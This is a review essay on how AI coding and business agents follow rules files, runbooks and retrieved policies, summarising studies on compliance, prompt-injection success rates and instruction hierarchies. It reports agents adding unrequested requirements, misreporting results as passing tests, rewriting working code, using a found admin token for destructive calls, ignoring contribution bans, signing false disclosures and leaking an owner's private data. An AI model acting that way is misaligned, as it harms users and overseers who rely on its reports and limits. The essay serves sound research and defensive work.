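Rules files often contain descriptions of the code written as commands. "Use print() for progress messages" may have described the code accurately when somebody wrote it. If the team later switches to a logging library without updating the file, the agent gets an instruction that contradicts every module in the project. Xu and Wu describe a real case at Supabase, which makes a database platform. For 13 days after its developers moved their dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file still described it as React 18 and advised against the newer patterns.

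Xu and Wu tested whether agents follow the rules file or the existing code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and the code consistently used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. The request described only what the feature should do, but adding it required four or five choices between the two conventions. Each convention was in the rules file for some projects and in the code for others, so a model's own preference couldn't explain the outcome.

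The agents followed the stale file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final reports but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two reports. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

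Xu and Wu repeated the runs with one sentence added to the user's personal file. The sentence instructed agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of choices. They rewrote no existing code, and every run passed its tests.

Xu and Wu attribute the result to training against prompt injection, which teaches models to give instructions priority over tool results. The stale rule arrived as an instruction, and the code arrived as a tool result. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how the rules file arrived. Models may follow an explicit command over a pattern implied by the code, wherever the command appears. Researchers could check by giving the agent the same file as a tool result, or by stating the code's convention in words.

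The added sentence also has a drawback when the code is out of date, which this design couldn't reveal because the file was always the outdated source. If a team had just decided to move from `print` to logging and had updated the file but not yet the code, an agent with the sentence would probably keep writing `print`. It couldn't tell from the two conflicting texts which one was newer.

### Four agents and one rules file

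Most of the rules in these experiments are conventions. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how a rules file affects an agent that reaches a security boundary, and compared the file with a gate. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code before the main run on 24 and 25 October 2026.

The rules file had 278 words, about a third of the census median, and covered the handling of money, time, passwords, logs and user input in a regulated business. The four agents were Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI with Google's Flash models, and the open-source OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each ran under three conditions: no file, the rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. The neutral file separates the effect of the rules from the effect of having more text in the context.

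Dhuri switched off the vendors' permission prompts to measure the effect of the rules file alone. In Codex CLI, the same setting also removed the sandbox. The results therefore don't show how the agents behave with their normal protections.

In the first part of the study, the agents did ordinary programming work on small web applications, with three steps per application and hidden tests at the end of each. Claude Code worked on 20 applications and the other agents on 12. Dhuri had expected the rules to prevent bugs, but found none. The automatic checkers flagged 31 passages, and Dhuri, without knowing which condition they came from, judged all 31 to be false alarms. Hidden test results differed between conditions for one agent.

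| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

The figures are the average share of hidden tests passed at the final step. Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI's perfect score with the neutral file shows that the rules caused the loss, which Dhuri traced to one line.

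That line required any operation that a client might retry to be idempotent, meaning that sending the same request twice has no more effect than sending it once. The program had to require an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends so that the program can recognise a repeat. The line's examples were webhooks and payments, but Codex CLI also applied the rule to other operations, such as issuing an access key. Its programs rejected requests without an idempotency key, which the hidden tests never sent.

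Elsewhere in the file, Dhuri had told the agents to implement exactly what each task asked and nothing more, and to resolve any ambiguous requirement by choosing the strictest reading consistent with the task. Dhuri hadn't planned this clash and accepts that the file's wording supports Codex CLI's reading. If anything, Codex CLI followed the file more closely than the other agents did, so its lower score did not come from ignoring the rules.

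Codex CLI's own reports gave little warning. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it said that the work was finished and that every test passed, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it had run did pass, including those it had written to match its own reading. Someone who relied on its summaries would have learned about the new requirement but not that the requirement went beyond the task.

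The size of the loss is not very meaningful. The applications were tiny, so one misreading could cause half a test suite to fail, and mistakes in the first step carried over into later ones. The 11 misleading reports came from four applications, and Dhuri ran each combination of agent, application and file only once, so another run might have gone differently.

### The same file at a boundary

The second part tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode in four situations where a forbidden action would have been convenient. It excluded Gemini CLI because the tool's prepaid credit had run out.

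- **A refused endpoint.** The permitted route returned an error, and the documentation described an older route, marked "do not use", that would have finished the job.
- **A destructive shortcut.** The agent's access token didn't work. A more powerful token lay in a file that the task didn't need, and the documentation described an administrative route that deletes data.
- **A planted instruction.** Text that the agent read during the task told it to send its token to another address.
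- **A planted package.** A file recommended an invented software package for a job that Python's standard library could do.

For each situation, Dhuri added one relevant rule to the rules file. The gate sat between the agent and a mock service, compared every request with a fixed list, and blocked and logged the forbidden ones. The gate covered the first three situations, which involve network requests. Dhuri tested three agents in five repositories on each of these situations, with and without the rules file, for a total of 90 runs behind the gate.

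| Situation | No file: attempts | Rules file: attempts | Neutral file, no gate: action went through to the service or project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused endpoint | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive shortcut | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted package (never gated) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 gated runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every one. Claude Code and Codex CLI made none in 60 gated runs, half of which had no rules file. The file therefore couldn't reduce attempts by those two agents, and something else, probably their training, must have kept them from trying.

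OpenCode's use of the powerful token is the clearest sign that the file changed behaviour at a boundary. It used the token in all five destructive-shortcut runs without a file, in four of five with the neutral file, and in none with a rule against using credentials it hadn't received for the task. But in one of the five runs with that rule, it sent seven requests to the destructive route, all of which the gate stopped. At least one used an administrator's token that OpenCode had found in a backup file. In its final report, OpenCode cited the requirement in AGENTS.md that a second person confirm any destructive call. That requirement was evidently in its context, and OpenCode could apply it correctly afterwards, but it had still sent the requests.

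### What the boundary test could not show

Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate. Because of a script error, both conditions ran only with the gate in the three network situations. The gate guaranteed an execution rate of zero, so it is unknown how often the agents would have succeeded without it. Only the neutral-file condition was run without the gate in these situations. The forbidden request reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, and the service refused it in 3 of the 7.

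The difference between these 7 runs and the 2 attempts with the rules file should not be attributed to the rules, because the no-file condition also had no rules and produced only 3 attempts. The gate also changed what the agents saw. In 6 of the gated runs, it removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it, leaving 84 runs in which an agent encountered the instruction.

The gate's log does allow a comparison of attempt rates, since an agent normally learns about the gate only from its first refusal. But there were only 3 attempts in 45 runs without the file and 2 in 45 runs with it, far too few to show whether the file made a difference. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the attempt rate would be about 1% to 18% without the file and about 1% to 15% with it. A study would need roughly 670 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a file that halved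 the attempt rate from 6.7% to 3.3%. Dhuri had set a minimum of 20 runs per condition for a verdict on any one situation but had only 15, so none of the four boundary hypotheses received a verdict.

The gate's perfect record is also a limited result, because Dhuri built the situations and knew every forbidden route in advance, so the list was complete. The study shows that a gate blocks what is on its list, but real teams have to write that list without knowing what an agent will try.

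### Strong influence and weak boundaries

Xu and Wu found that a single line in a file could outweigh a project's entire code, while Dhuri concludes that a rules file is only advice. Both can be right, because a rule can change behaviour a great deal and still leave many violations. In one experiment, McMillan's comment rule raised compliance from zero to 68% of functions, but the other 32% still violated it.

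The harm from the remaining violations depends on the rule. If an agent follows a logging convention 90% of the time, a reviewer can correct the rest, but the same rate for a ban on deleting customer data would be disastrous. Agents probably follow such a ban more often, because they are already cautious about deletion, but none of these studies measured the rate precisely enough to rely on.

A file's influence also depends on text its author doesn't control. Xu and Wu's added sentence was in the user's personal file, and it moved the agents from almost always following the project's file to almost always following the code. A developer who commits a rule to a shared repository can't see what each colleague has written in their personal file. The added sentence helped in the stale projects, but a careless one could weaken a rule that still matters.

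The model that reads a rules file can also change. Four agents received the same 278 words, and one interpreted a line differently from the other three. A team may also end up using a model it didn't choose. Dhuri meant to test Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the command didn't name a model, so the tool used its default, GPT-6.1 Sol. A gate with a fixed list would have blocked the same requests from either model.

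However, developers can't move all their security rules into such controls. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) found that Claude Code had a matching built-in control for only about 4% to 16% of the security rules extracted from 481 public CLAUDE.md files.

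## Runbooks and policies retrieved during the work

A rules file enters the agent's context automatically, but the agent usually has to fetch a runbook or company policy. A rule in one of these documents can prevent a forbidden action only if the agent looks for the document, finds the current version, reads it correctly, and acts on it.

Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action at rate *a*₀ when it doesn't know the policy, and at rate *a*₁ when it has the current text and understands it. If *q* is the share of runs that get through the first three steps, the attempt rate is

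*a* = *a*₀ − *q*(*a*₀ − *a*₁)

An agent that gets each of those three steps right 90% of the time has a *q* of about 73%. Even if it never knowingly breaks the policy (*a*₁ = 0), more than a quarter of the original attempts remain. The formula assumes that runs with a successful lookup are otherwise like the rest, and that a failed lookup is no worse than having no policy. The second assumption fails when the agent finds a policy the company has withdrawn.

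### Looking for the document

Agents rarely look for a policy that nobody mentions. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, published in July 2026, tested this on 106 real issues from 49 open-source repositories. Each project has written rules for AI-generated contributions. Some ban them, and others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or leave a step to a human. The agents had to fix the issue, commit the change, and write a description for a pull request, which is a request to merge the change into the project.

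The researchers compared four conditions:

- **Untouched workspace.** The agent got the repository as any contributor would.
- **Reminder.** One sentence in AGENTS.md told the agent that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's policy.
- **Quote.** AGENTS.md contained the relevant clause word for word.
- **Feedback.** After a violation in the untouched workspace, the agent received one message that named the violated clause and asked for a correction.

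In the untouched workspaces, agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). That count excludes projects whose rule was already in a file the harness loads automatically. Of the 248 violations, 242 occurred in runs where the agent never opened the policy.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Untouched | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
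| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quote | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run the checks | Untouched | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quote | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Don't contribute | Untouched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quote | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
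| | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |

Each percentage is the share of runs that complied, mostly out of 25 to 30, so a difference of one or two runs means little. The feedback rows also count the runs that had complied without feedback.

GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of untouched workspaces, although agents rarely opened the policy. It evidently checks its work by default, so a high compliance rate does not prove that an agent consulted the policy.

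Quoting the clause raised disclosure for three of the four agents, but verification rose only after feedback. These counts only partly support the claim in the paper's summary that a reminder, a quotation or feedback can each restore both disclosure and verification. Most of the policy reads in the logs also came after feedback, which suggests that the reminder prompted few agents to open the policy file.

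Even an explicit instruction to read the documentation often fails. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SWE-CC from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects. They extracted 823 mandatory rules and wrote a program to check each one against the finished pull request and the agent's actions along the way. They tested four models, each in two harnesses, on 500 tasks.

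In one setting, the prompt gave the agents the addresses of the policy documents and told them to look there before starting. The agents tried to fetch a document in 28.9% of runs and obtained policy text in 12.6%. The other attempts failed because the harness cut off long outputs or the agent mishandled the response. GPT-5.6 Luna obtained policy text in 43.2% of its runs in the better of the two harnesses, while Kimi K2.5 did so in less than 1% of its runs in either.

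In the other setting, the researchers put the extracted rules in a single local file and told the agents to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and average compliance rose from 57% to 66%. If the whole rise came from the additional runs in which agents saw the rules, seeing them raised compliance in those runs by about 11 percentage points on average. The file was also tidier than the original documents, so some of the gain may have come from easier reading.

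The average hides large differences between kinds of rules. In one harness, compliance with rules about commits rose from 63% without the file to 90% with it, while compliance with rules about programming style only rose from 84% to 86%. Models already write conventional code, but commit rules differ between projects, so the file has to supply them. Django, for example, requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one. Agents did worst on rules about AI-assisted contributions, following 21% of them without the file and 31% with it.

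These rates are somewhat uncertain, because two engineers who inspected 150 of the checking programs accepted only 87% of them. In the runs that solved the task, about half of the violations were in the agent's actions, such as committing before running the tests, rather than in the finished work. An agent that looks up the rules only when it writes the pull request is too late to prevent these violations, and a reviewer who sees only the finished work can't detect them.

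### Finding the right text

An agent that searches may still miss a rule that applies, because many search tools return the passages that most resemble the query. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) gives the example of an employee who requests notebooks. A universal rule in the finance policy applied, but the search didn't return it because its wording had little to do with notebooks. The broadest prohibitions may be the easiest to miss, since they seldom mention the specific thing requested.

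Search results also depend on the agent's queries. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated bank customer service with 698 documents. A task requires 18.6 of them on average. With the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57% of the necessary documents, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning retrieved 28%. With all 698 documents in the prompt, the best models completed about 12% of tasks, roughly half the share that the best model completed with search.

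Companies also replace their policies, and old versions tend to remain in storage. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested five memory systems, which store facts for an agent and return those that seem relevant. Several mark a withdrawn record as invalid instead of deleting it, so that people can audit the history. The researchers stored a withdrawn policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and recorded what the agent did. In one scenario, the new policy no longer let a single reviewer approve a software release.

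Two set-ups marked the withdrawn policy as invalid but still returned it to the agent. These were Graphiti with its default settings, and mem0 after the researchers switched off the setting that normally hides expired records. Both ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario. The agent received only the text of each record, without the mark, so it saw two contradictory policies and no sign of which was in force. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

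The rate was 81.0% in the four scenarios where the prompt didn't prohibit the action, and 12.9% in the five where it did. The researchers warn that the two groups aren't a controlled comparison, so the prohibitions may not explain the difference. The scenarios, the available actions and the number of irrelevant facts all differed, and the study never ran the same scenario with and without its prohibition. Models may also refuse some of the prohibited actions, such as deleting audit logs, whatever the prompt contains.

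In one of the four scenarios without a prohibition, unlike the other three, the old record is a direct command to grant access. Excluding that scenario, the rate in that group is 86.7%. Among the scenarios with a prohibition, the backup scenario produced most of the violations. It was the only one whose prohibition had an exception (written approval from the chief information security officer) and the only one whose withdrawn policy stated that it took precedence, so it is unclear which of the two features led agents to violate the prohibition.

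The most effective remedy was a retrieval filter that excluded records marked invalid; with it, agents took the unsafe action in none of 1,620 trials. The filter is an enforced control over what the model reads. It does not block the action, but here it removed the reason for taking it. An added instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate of unsafe actions only from 43.1% to 37.2%, which is unsurprising because nothing in the context identified the superseded fact. A check on the agent's chosen action lowered the rate only to 18.1%, even though the researchers gave the checker the text of the withdrawn policies.

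The filter works only if the system has marked the old record. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary prose and left the systems to detect it, Graphiti recorded the withdrawal in 4 of 9 scenarios and a related product, Zep, in 6 of 9. The other three systems recorded none. Zep doesn't expose the mark to applications, so they can't filter on it.

The researchers therefore built a guard that compares the returned records and, when two conflict, withholds the older one. The guard eliminated unsafe actions on mem0 with unmarked records, but agents on Zep still took the unsafe action in 315 of 810 trials. It also sometimes withheld policies that were in force. An early version inferred which record was older from the order of the search results. With one system, it withheld the current policy every time, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

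Agents could investigate which record applies, but they often stop too soon. In one question from *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark built on a company's records, the amounts conflict, but one field names the authoritative system. Claude Fable 5.1 found that field in every run. In two other questions, nothing named the right record, and the agent had to infer it, for example by noticing that a project had stopped changing on a certain day. Only one of twelve agents' 72 runs on those two questions produced a correct answer. The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on them than on any other questions and never declined to answer.

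This suggests writing a policy's status into the text itself. A first line such as "Withdrawn on 3 March, replaced by policy 12" reaches the model with the rest of the passage, unless the search tool splits the document and returns only the later part.

### Reading and acting

To test the later steps without search, Shi and colleagues put exactly the necessary documents in the prompt. Average success rose to 32%, from 17% to 19% with search, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 40%. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, ran five other models on the same tasks. The models' success rates were 21% to 53% with the right documents and 5% to 21% with search.

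Agents with the right policy in front of them can score this low while still following it most of the time, because a task requires about 9.5 tool calls on average and a single wrong change to the bank's database fails the whole task. If every call were equally difficult and independent, getting 89% of them right would produce a 32% success rate. The models also date from early 2026 or before.

In some failures, though, the agents clearly had the policy and misapplied it. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to settle the dispute first, but many agents handled the requests in the customer's sequence. In another, the system reports that a dispute is still under review. The customer then claims the bank has approved it, and many agents paid out the credit without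 checking.

The order of steps matters greatly in a runbook, but agents can skip steps or take them out of sequence. *StepFly* (2025), a Microsoft system for carrying out troubleshooting guides, has the agent follow an explicit workflow to reduce these errors. It reached a success rate of about 94% with GPT-4.1, well above the other methods tested.

Agents can understand a rule and still not follow it. In the study of contribution rules, three of the four agents never declined even when a project's ban on AI contributions was quoted in their context, and GPT-5.5 declined in only 3 of 30 runs. When feedback explicitly told the agents to withdraw their work, GPT-5.5 kept it in all 30 cases. Evidence on rules that reserve a step for a human is limited because few projects had one. No agent followed such a rule in the 37 runs without intervention, and feedback corrected only three runs, all by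 DeepSeek.

Under the strict scoring for bans, an agent counted as compliant only if it said it was declining because of the policy. An agent that fixed the bug and warned the user not to submit the fix would probably have failed, though many users would find that more helpful than a refusal. The results show that agents don't stop work because of a ban, but they are weaker evidence that agents would submit a forbidden contribution after warning against it.

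Some disclosures had the required form but were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes disclosed the use of AI but signed the work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had taken part. A simple check for a disclosure would have passed this output.

An agent can succeed at one of the four steps and fail at another. In one experiment with a refund policy, nearly all agents retrieved the policy, but many still broke it. A retrieved document can also contain planted instructions, in which case reading it carefully may make matters worse.

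### A support agent that consults the runbook first

One way to handle the first step is to design the agent's work around the lookup. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that helped a software team at Amazon Web Services with 232 incidents over 17 weeks. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model.

When an alarm or a customer request opened a ticket, the agent searched the team's runbooks, looked at previous tickets and logs, and posted a comment with a likely cause and recommended steps. The median time to the first comment was 36 seconds. The on-call engineer then decided what to do and took any action.

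D'Antonio and Xie write that the prompt enforces consulting the runbook first, but this is only a written rule. The coordinating prompt in their appendix doesn't state the rule plainly, and for alarms from two services, the instruction is to fetch the logs first. They didn't measure how often the agent began with the runbook.

In the last nine weeks, the team added a second agent to find gaps in the runbooks. The repair process had four stages:

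1. When an engineer closed a ticket, the second agent compared the first agent's comment with what had actually resolved the incident.
2. It searched the runbooks again and treated the difference as a possible gap.
3. It posted suggested edits on the ticket.
4. An engineer turned the useful suggestions into a change request, which went through the same review as changes to code.

The review caught mistakes, including a suggested step that checked a log file the service didn't have. The agent had apparently generalised from another service's runbook. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting the agent read its own earlier feedback, because it can treat its own errors as evidence for a bad solution.

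The comparison in the first stage doesn't always show what went wrong. The first agent's comment may differ from the real fix because the runbook lacks a step, the search missed the right page, or the agent misread it. A second search helps distinguish these causes, but with the same tool it may well miss the same page. A team that adds text every time the search misses a page will end up with longer runbooks that are harder to search.

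It isn't clear whether the gap-finding agent led to more repairs. By the study's weekly counts, engineers made 28 runbook changes over 77 tickets before the team added the agent and 21 changes over 155 tickets afterwards. The later weeks were busier, and engineers had perhaps already fixed the obvious gaps, so the agent may still have helped. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that the number of updates doesn't convincingly prove success.

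They are more optimistic about the time to resolve an incident, which they describe as trending downward. But in their tables, the average for alarm tickets rose from about 4.2 days in the first eight weeks to 4.7 days in the last nine. There was no comparison group, and many other things affect how long a ticket stays open. The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it.

### The same task with and without the document

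Few researchers have run the same task with and without a policy or runbook, and those who have mostly measured whether the agent could do the job rather than whether it obeyed a prohibition.

Shi and colleagues removed the whole document collection from their banking tasks, and average success fell to about 2%. Two of the 97 tasks test whether the agent avoids inventing an answer when the information is missing, which explains most or all of that 2%. The documents also name 51 tools that the agent can't otherwise use, so the agents failed partly because they had no means of acting. The test therefore doesn't measure how often an agent with working tools would break a policy it hadn't read.

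*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* comes closer to measuring whether agents obey policy. Over ten scenarios with four runs each, agents without policy documents handled 30% of requests in line with policy, and often went ahead with requests that a policy forbade. Document search raised the figure to 70% with GPT-4.1 and 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A curated store of organisational knowledge raised it to 88% and 95% respectively. The gain from the text is large, although ten scenarios are few, and the notebook example shows why some violations remained with search.

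*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) removed policies from an agent on 26 business tasks, with three runs per task. The agent's success rate was 46.2% with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. Software matched policies to the situation and inserted them into the context, so the agent didn't have to look for them. The added text included a statement of which questions the agent can't answer, warnings about particular tools, and a procedure for questions that need several data sources. Much of this text is advice on how to do the tasks correctly, so the gain is weak evidence about whether an agent obeys rules that go against what it would otherwise do.

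Lim and colleagues varied written procedures instead of policy documents. They added three files to the system prompt, which described how to conduct a conversation, handle banking requests and search for information. When the agents already had the right documents, the files helped on 36 tasks and hurt on 49. When the agents had to search, the files helped on 37 tasks and hurt on 22. Neither result is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is (p = 0.016). A short procedure that is always in the context may therefore compensate for some failed searches but add little when the agent has found the right documents.

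Researchers sometimes don't test an agent without retrieved documents because they consider the outcome obvious. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) evaluated a customer-support agent on 132 real cases and argued that an agent without retrieval couldn't pass, since a passing answer must contain exact passages from internal articles. That is true under this scoring rule, but it doesn't show how much worse the agent's advice would have been without the articles.

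The evidence for operational runbooks is even thinner. *StepFly* compares different ways of carrying out a troubleshooting guide, and D'Antonio and Xie had the agent active on every incident, so neither tests how the agent behaves without a runbook. A team with a similar system could run that test fairly easily, because a person still decides what to do. It could switch off the runbook search for a random half of incoming tickets, and have engineers who don't know which tickets are which judge how many of the agent's recommended steps the runbook would have forbidden.

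## When other text contradicts the rule

An agent may find and read a policy but still follow other text in its context that contradicts it. For example, a customer may insist on an exception, or a web page may contain a planted instruction. The agent's choice depends largely on how its developers trained the model to rank conflicting text.

### One stream of text

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. For example, a shop's website can look up a customer by sending the database the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far.

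The marks that show each message's role are tokens in the same stream as the messages, so a rule and the text that contradicts it both affect the probability of a forbidden tool call. Training gives the model examples of how to respond to text from each role. If the training works, a line in an email such as "ignore the refund limit" hardly changes the probability of a refund over the limit, but the model's design doesn't guarantee that the line has no effect.

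A mark also shows only how a text reached the model. The company's own policy, a colleague's message and a stranger's web page can all arrive as tool results with the same mark.

### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) proposes a fixed ranking for such conflicts, with the operator's system message first, then the user's messages, then tool results. The model should disregard a lower-ranked instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For example, a chatbot set up by its operator to sell cars should comply if a user asks it to speak Spanish. If the user tells it that it is now a gardening assistant, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

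The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples:

- **Compatible instructions.** They split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level.
- **Conflicting instructions.** They added a lower-level instruction that went against a higher one. The model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower one.

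In their training examples for web browsing, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a page as conflicting with higher-priority instructions. Compared with a model trained without such examples, resistance to attacks rose by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also refused or ignored more harmless requests in two tests that used requests designed to look suspicious. The researchers expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

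Writing the ranking into the system prompt worked much less well than training the model to follow it. This isn't surprising, because a written rule about which text has priority is itself only more text for the model to read. In some tests, combining training with the written ranking worked best.

The hierarchy is a problem for retrieved policies and runbooks because they are tool results. A refund policy, for example, ranks below the customer who wants the refund. An operator can solve this by telling the agent in the system prompt to follow the policy documents, which gives them the operator's authority. But anyone who can add text to those documents then gets the same authority. Ignoring all instructions in tool results isn't practical either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents often have to follow instructions they find, for example when they learn to use a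 service from its documentation.

Three levels may also be too few for current products. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five, based on commercial systems. According to its review of earlier work, no published training method uses more than three or four levels, and none penalises violations more heavily when the rule is more important.

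### How often planted instructions succeed

Developers and security firms test the bottom of the hierarchy by planting instructions in material an agent reads and counting how often the agent follows them. In an early test that Lee and Lee cite, such attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent roughly 24% of the time, and reinforced attacks succeeded nearly twice as often.

Rates for some recent models are much lower. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

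| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic reported the Opus results in its own system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, so it may have chosen a benchmark on which its models do well. The large gap between developers is still informative because the benchmark was the same for all seven models.

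Success rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Similarly, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks made directly through chat and higher ones against attacks through tools and external content.

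It is safest to compare attack success rates within a single test, because a rate depends on both the model and the attacker. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, yet VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards. The newer model may have been weaker at this task, or it may have faced a stronger attacker.

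The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But real attackers don't draw at random from a test set, and they may find something the testers didn't try. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

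### Low rates over many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt adds up, as in the earlier example of 100 tasks. The next table compares the measured rates with the rates we would expect if each attempt were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

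| Model and setting | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

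The measured rates climb steeply but stay below what they would be if attempts were independent, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, as with the backup scenario in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. An attacker succeeds quickly in the easy ones and may fail every time in the hard ones. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in about a fifth of cases without safeguards, and in 42.9% with Anthropic's safeguards on.

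Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of hijacked agents is 20, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

These rates apply only when an attack is present, and most web pages and emails contain none, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary tasks go wrong. Repeated attempts also leave traces. David C advises organisations to log tool calls and investigate failed ones, since an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works.

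### A user who rewords or insists

Users can also talk an agent out of a refusal without planting anything. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with email accounts, chat, lasting memory files and a command line. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, and the other participants tried to make it misbehave, often just by asking, complaining or insisting. The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could edit their own instruction files.

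One agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in its owner's email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the social security number, a bank account and medical details. Nobody had marked this information as secret, so the agent didn't break a written rule. The refusal seems to have depended on how the stranger worded the request, much as the prohibitions in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* worked only on requests that shared their vocabulary.

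In another case, an agent called Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy as too small. Ash first offered to remove the researcher's name, then deleted all six names from its memory files, and finally agreed to leave the chat server. It refused to delete its entire memory file. Ash kept promising to leave for more than an hour. It announced over a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. When its owner wrote that this was Ash's server, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

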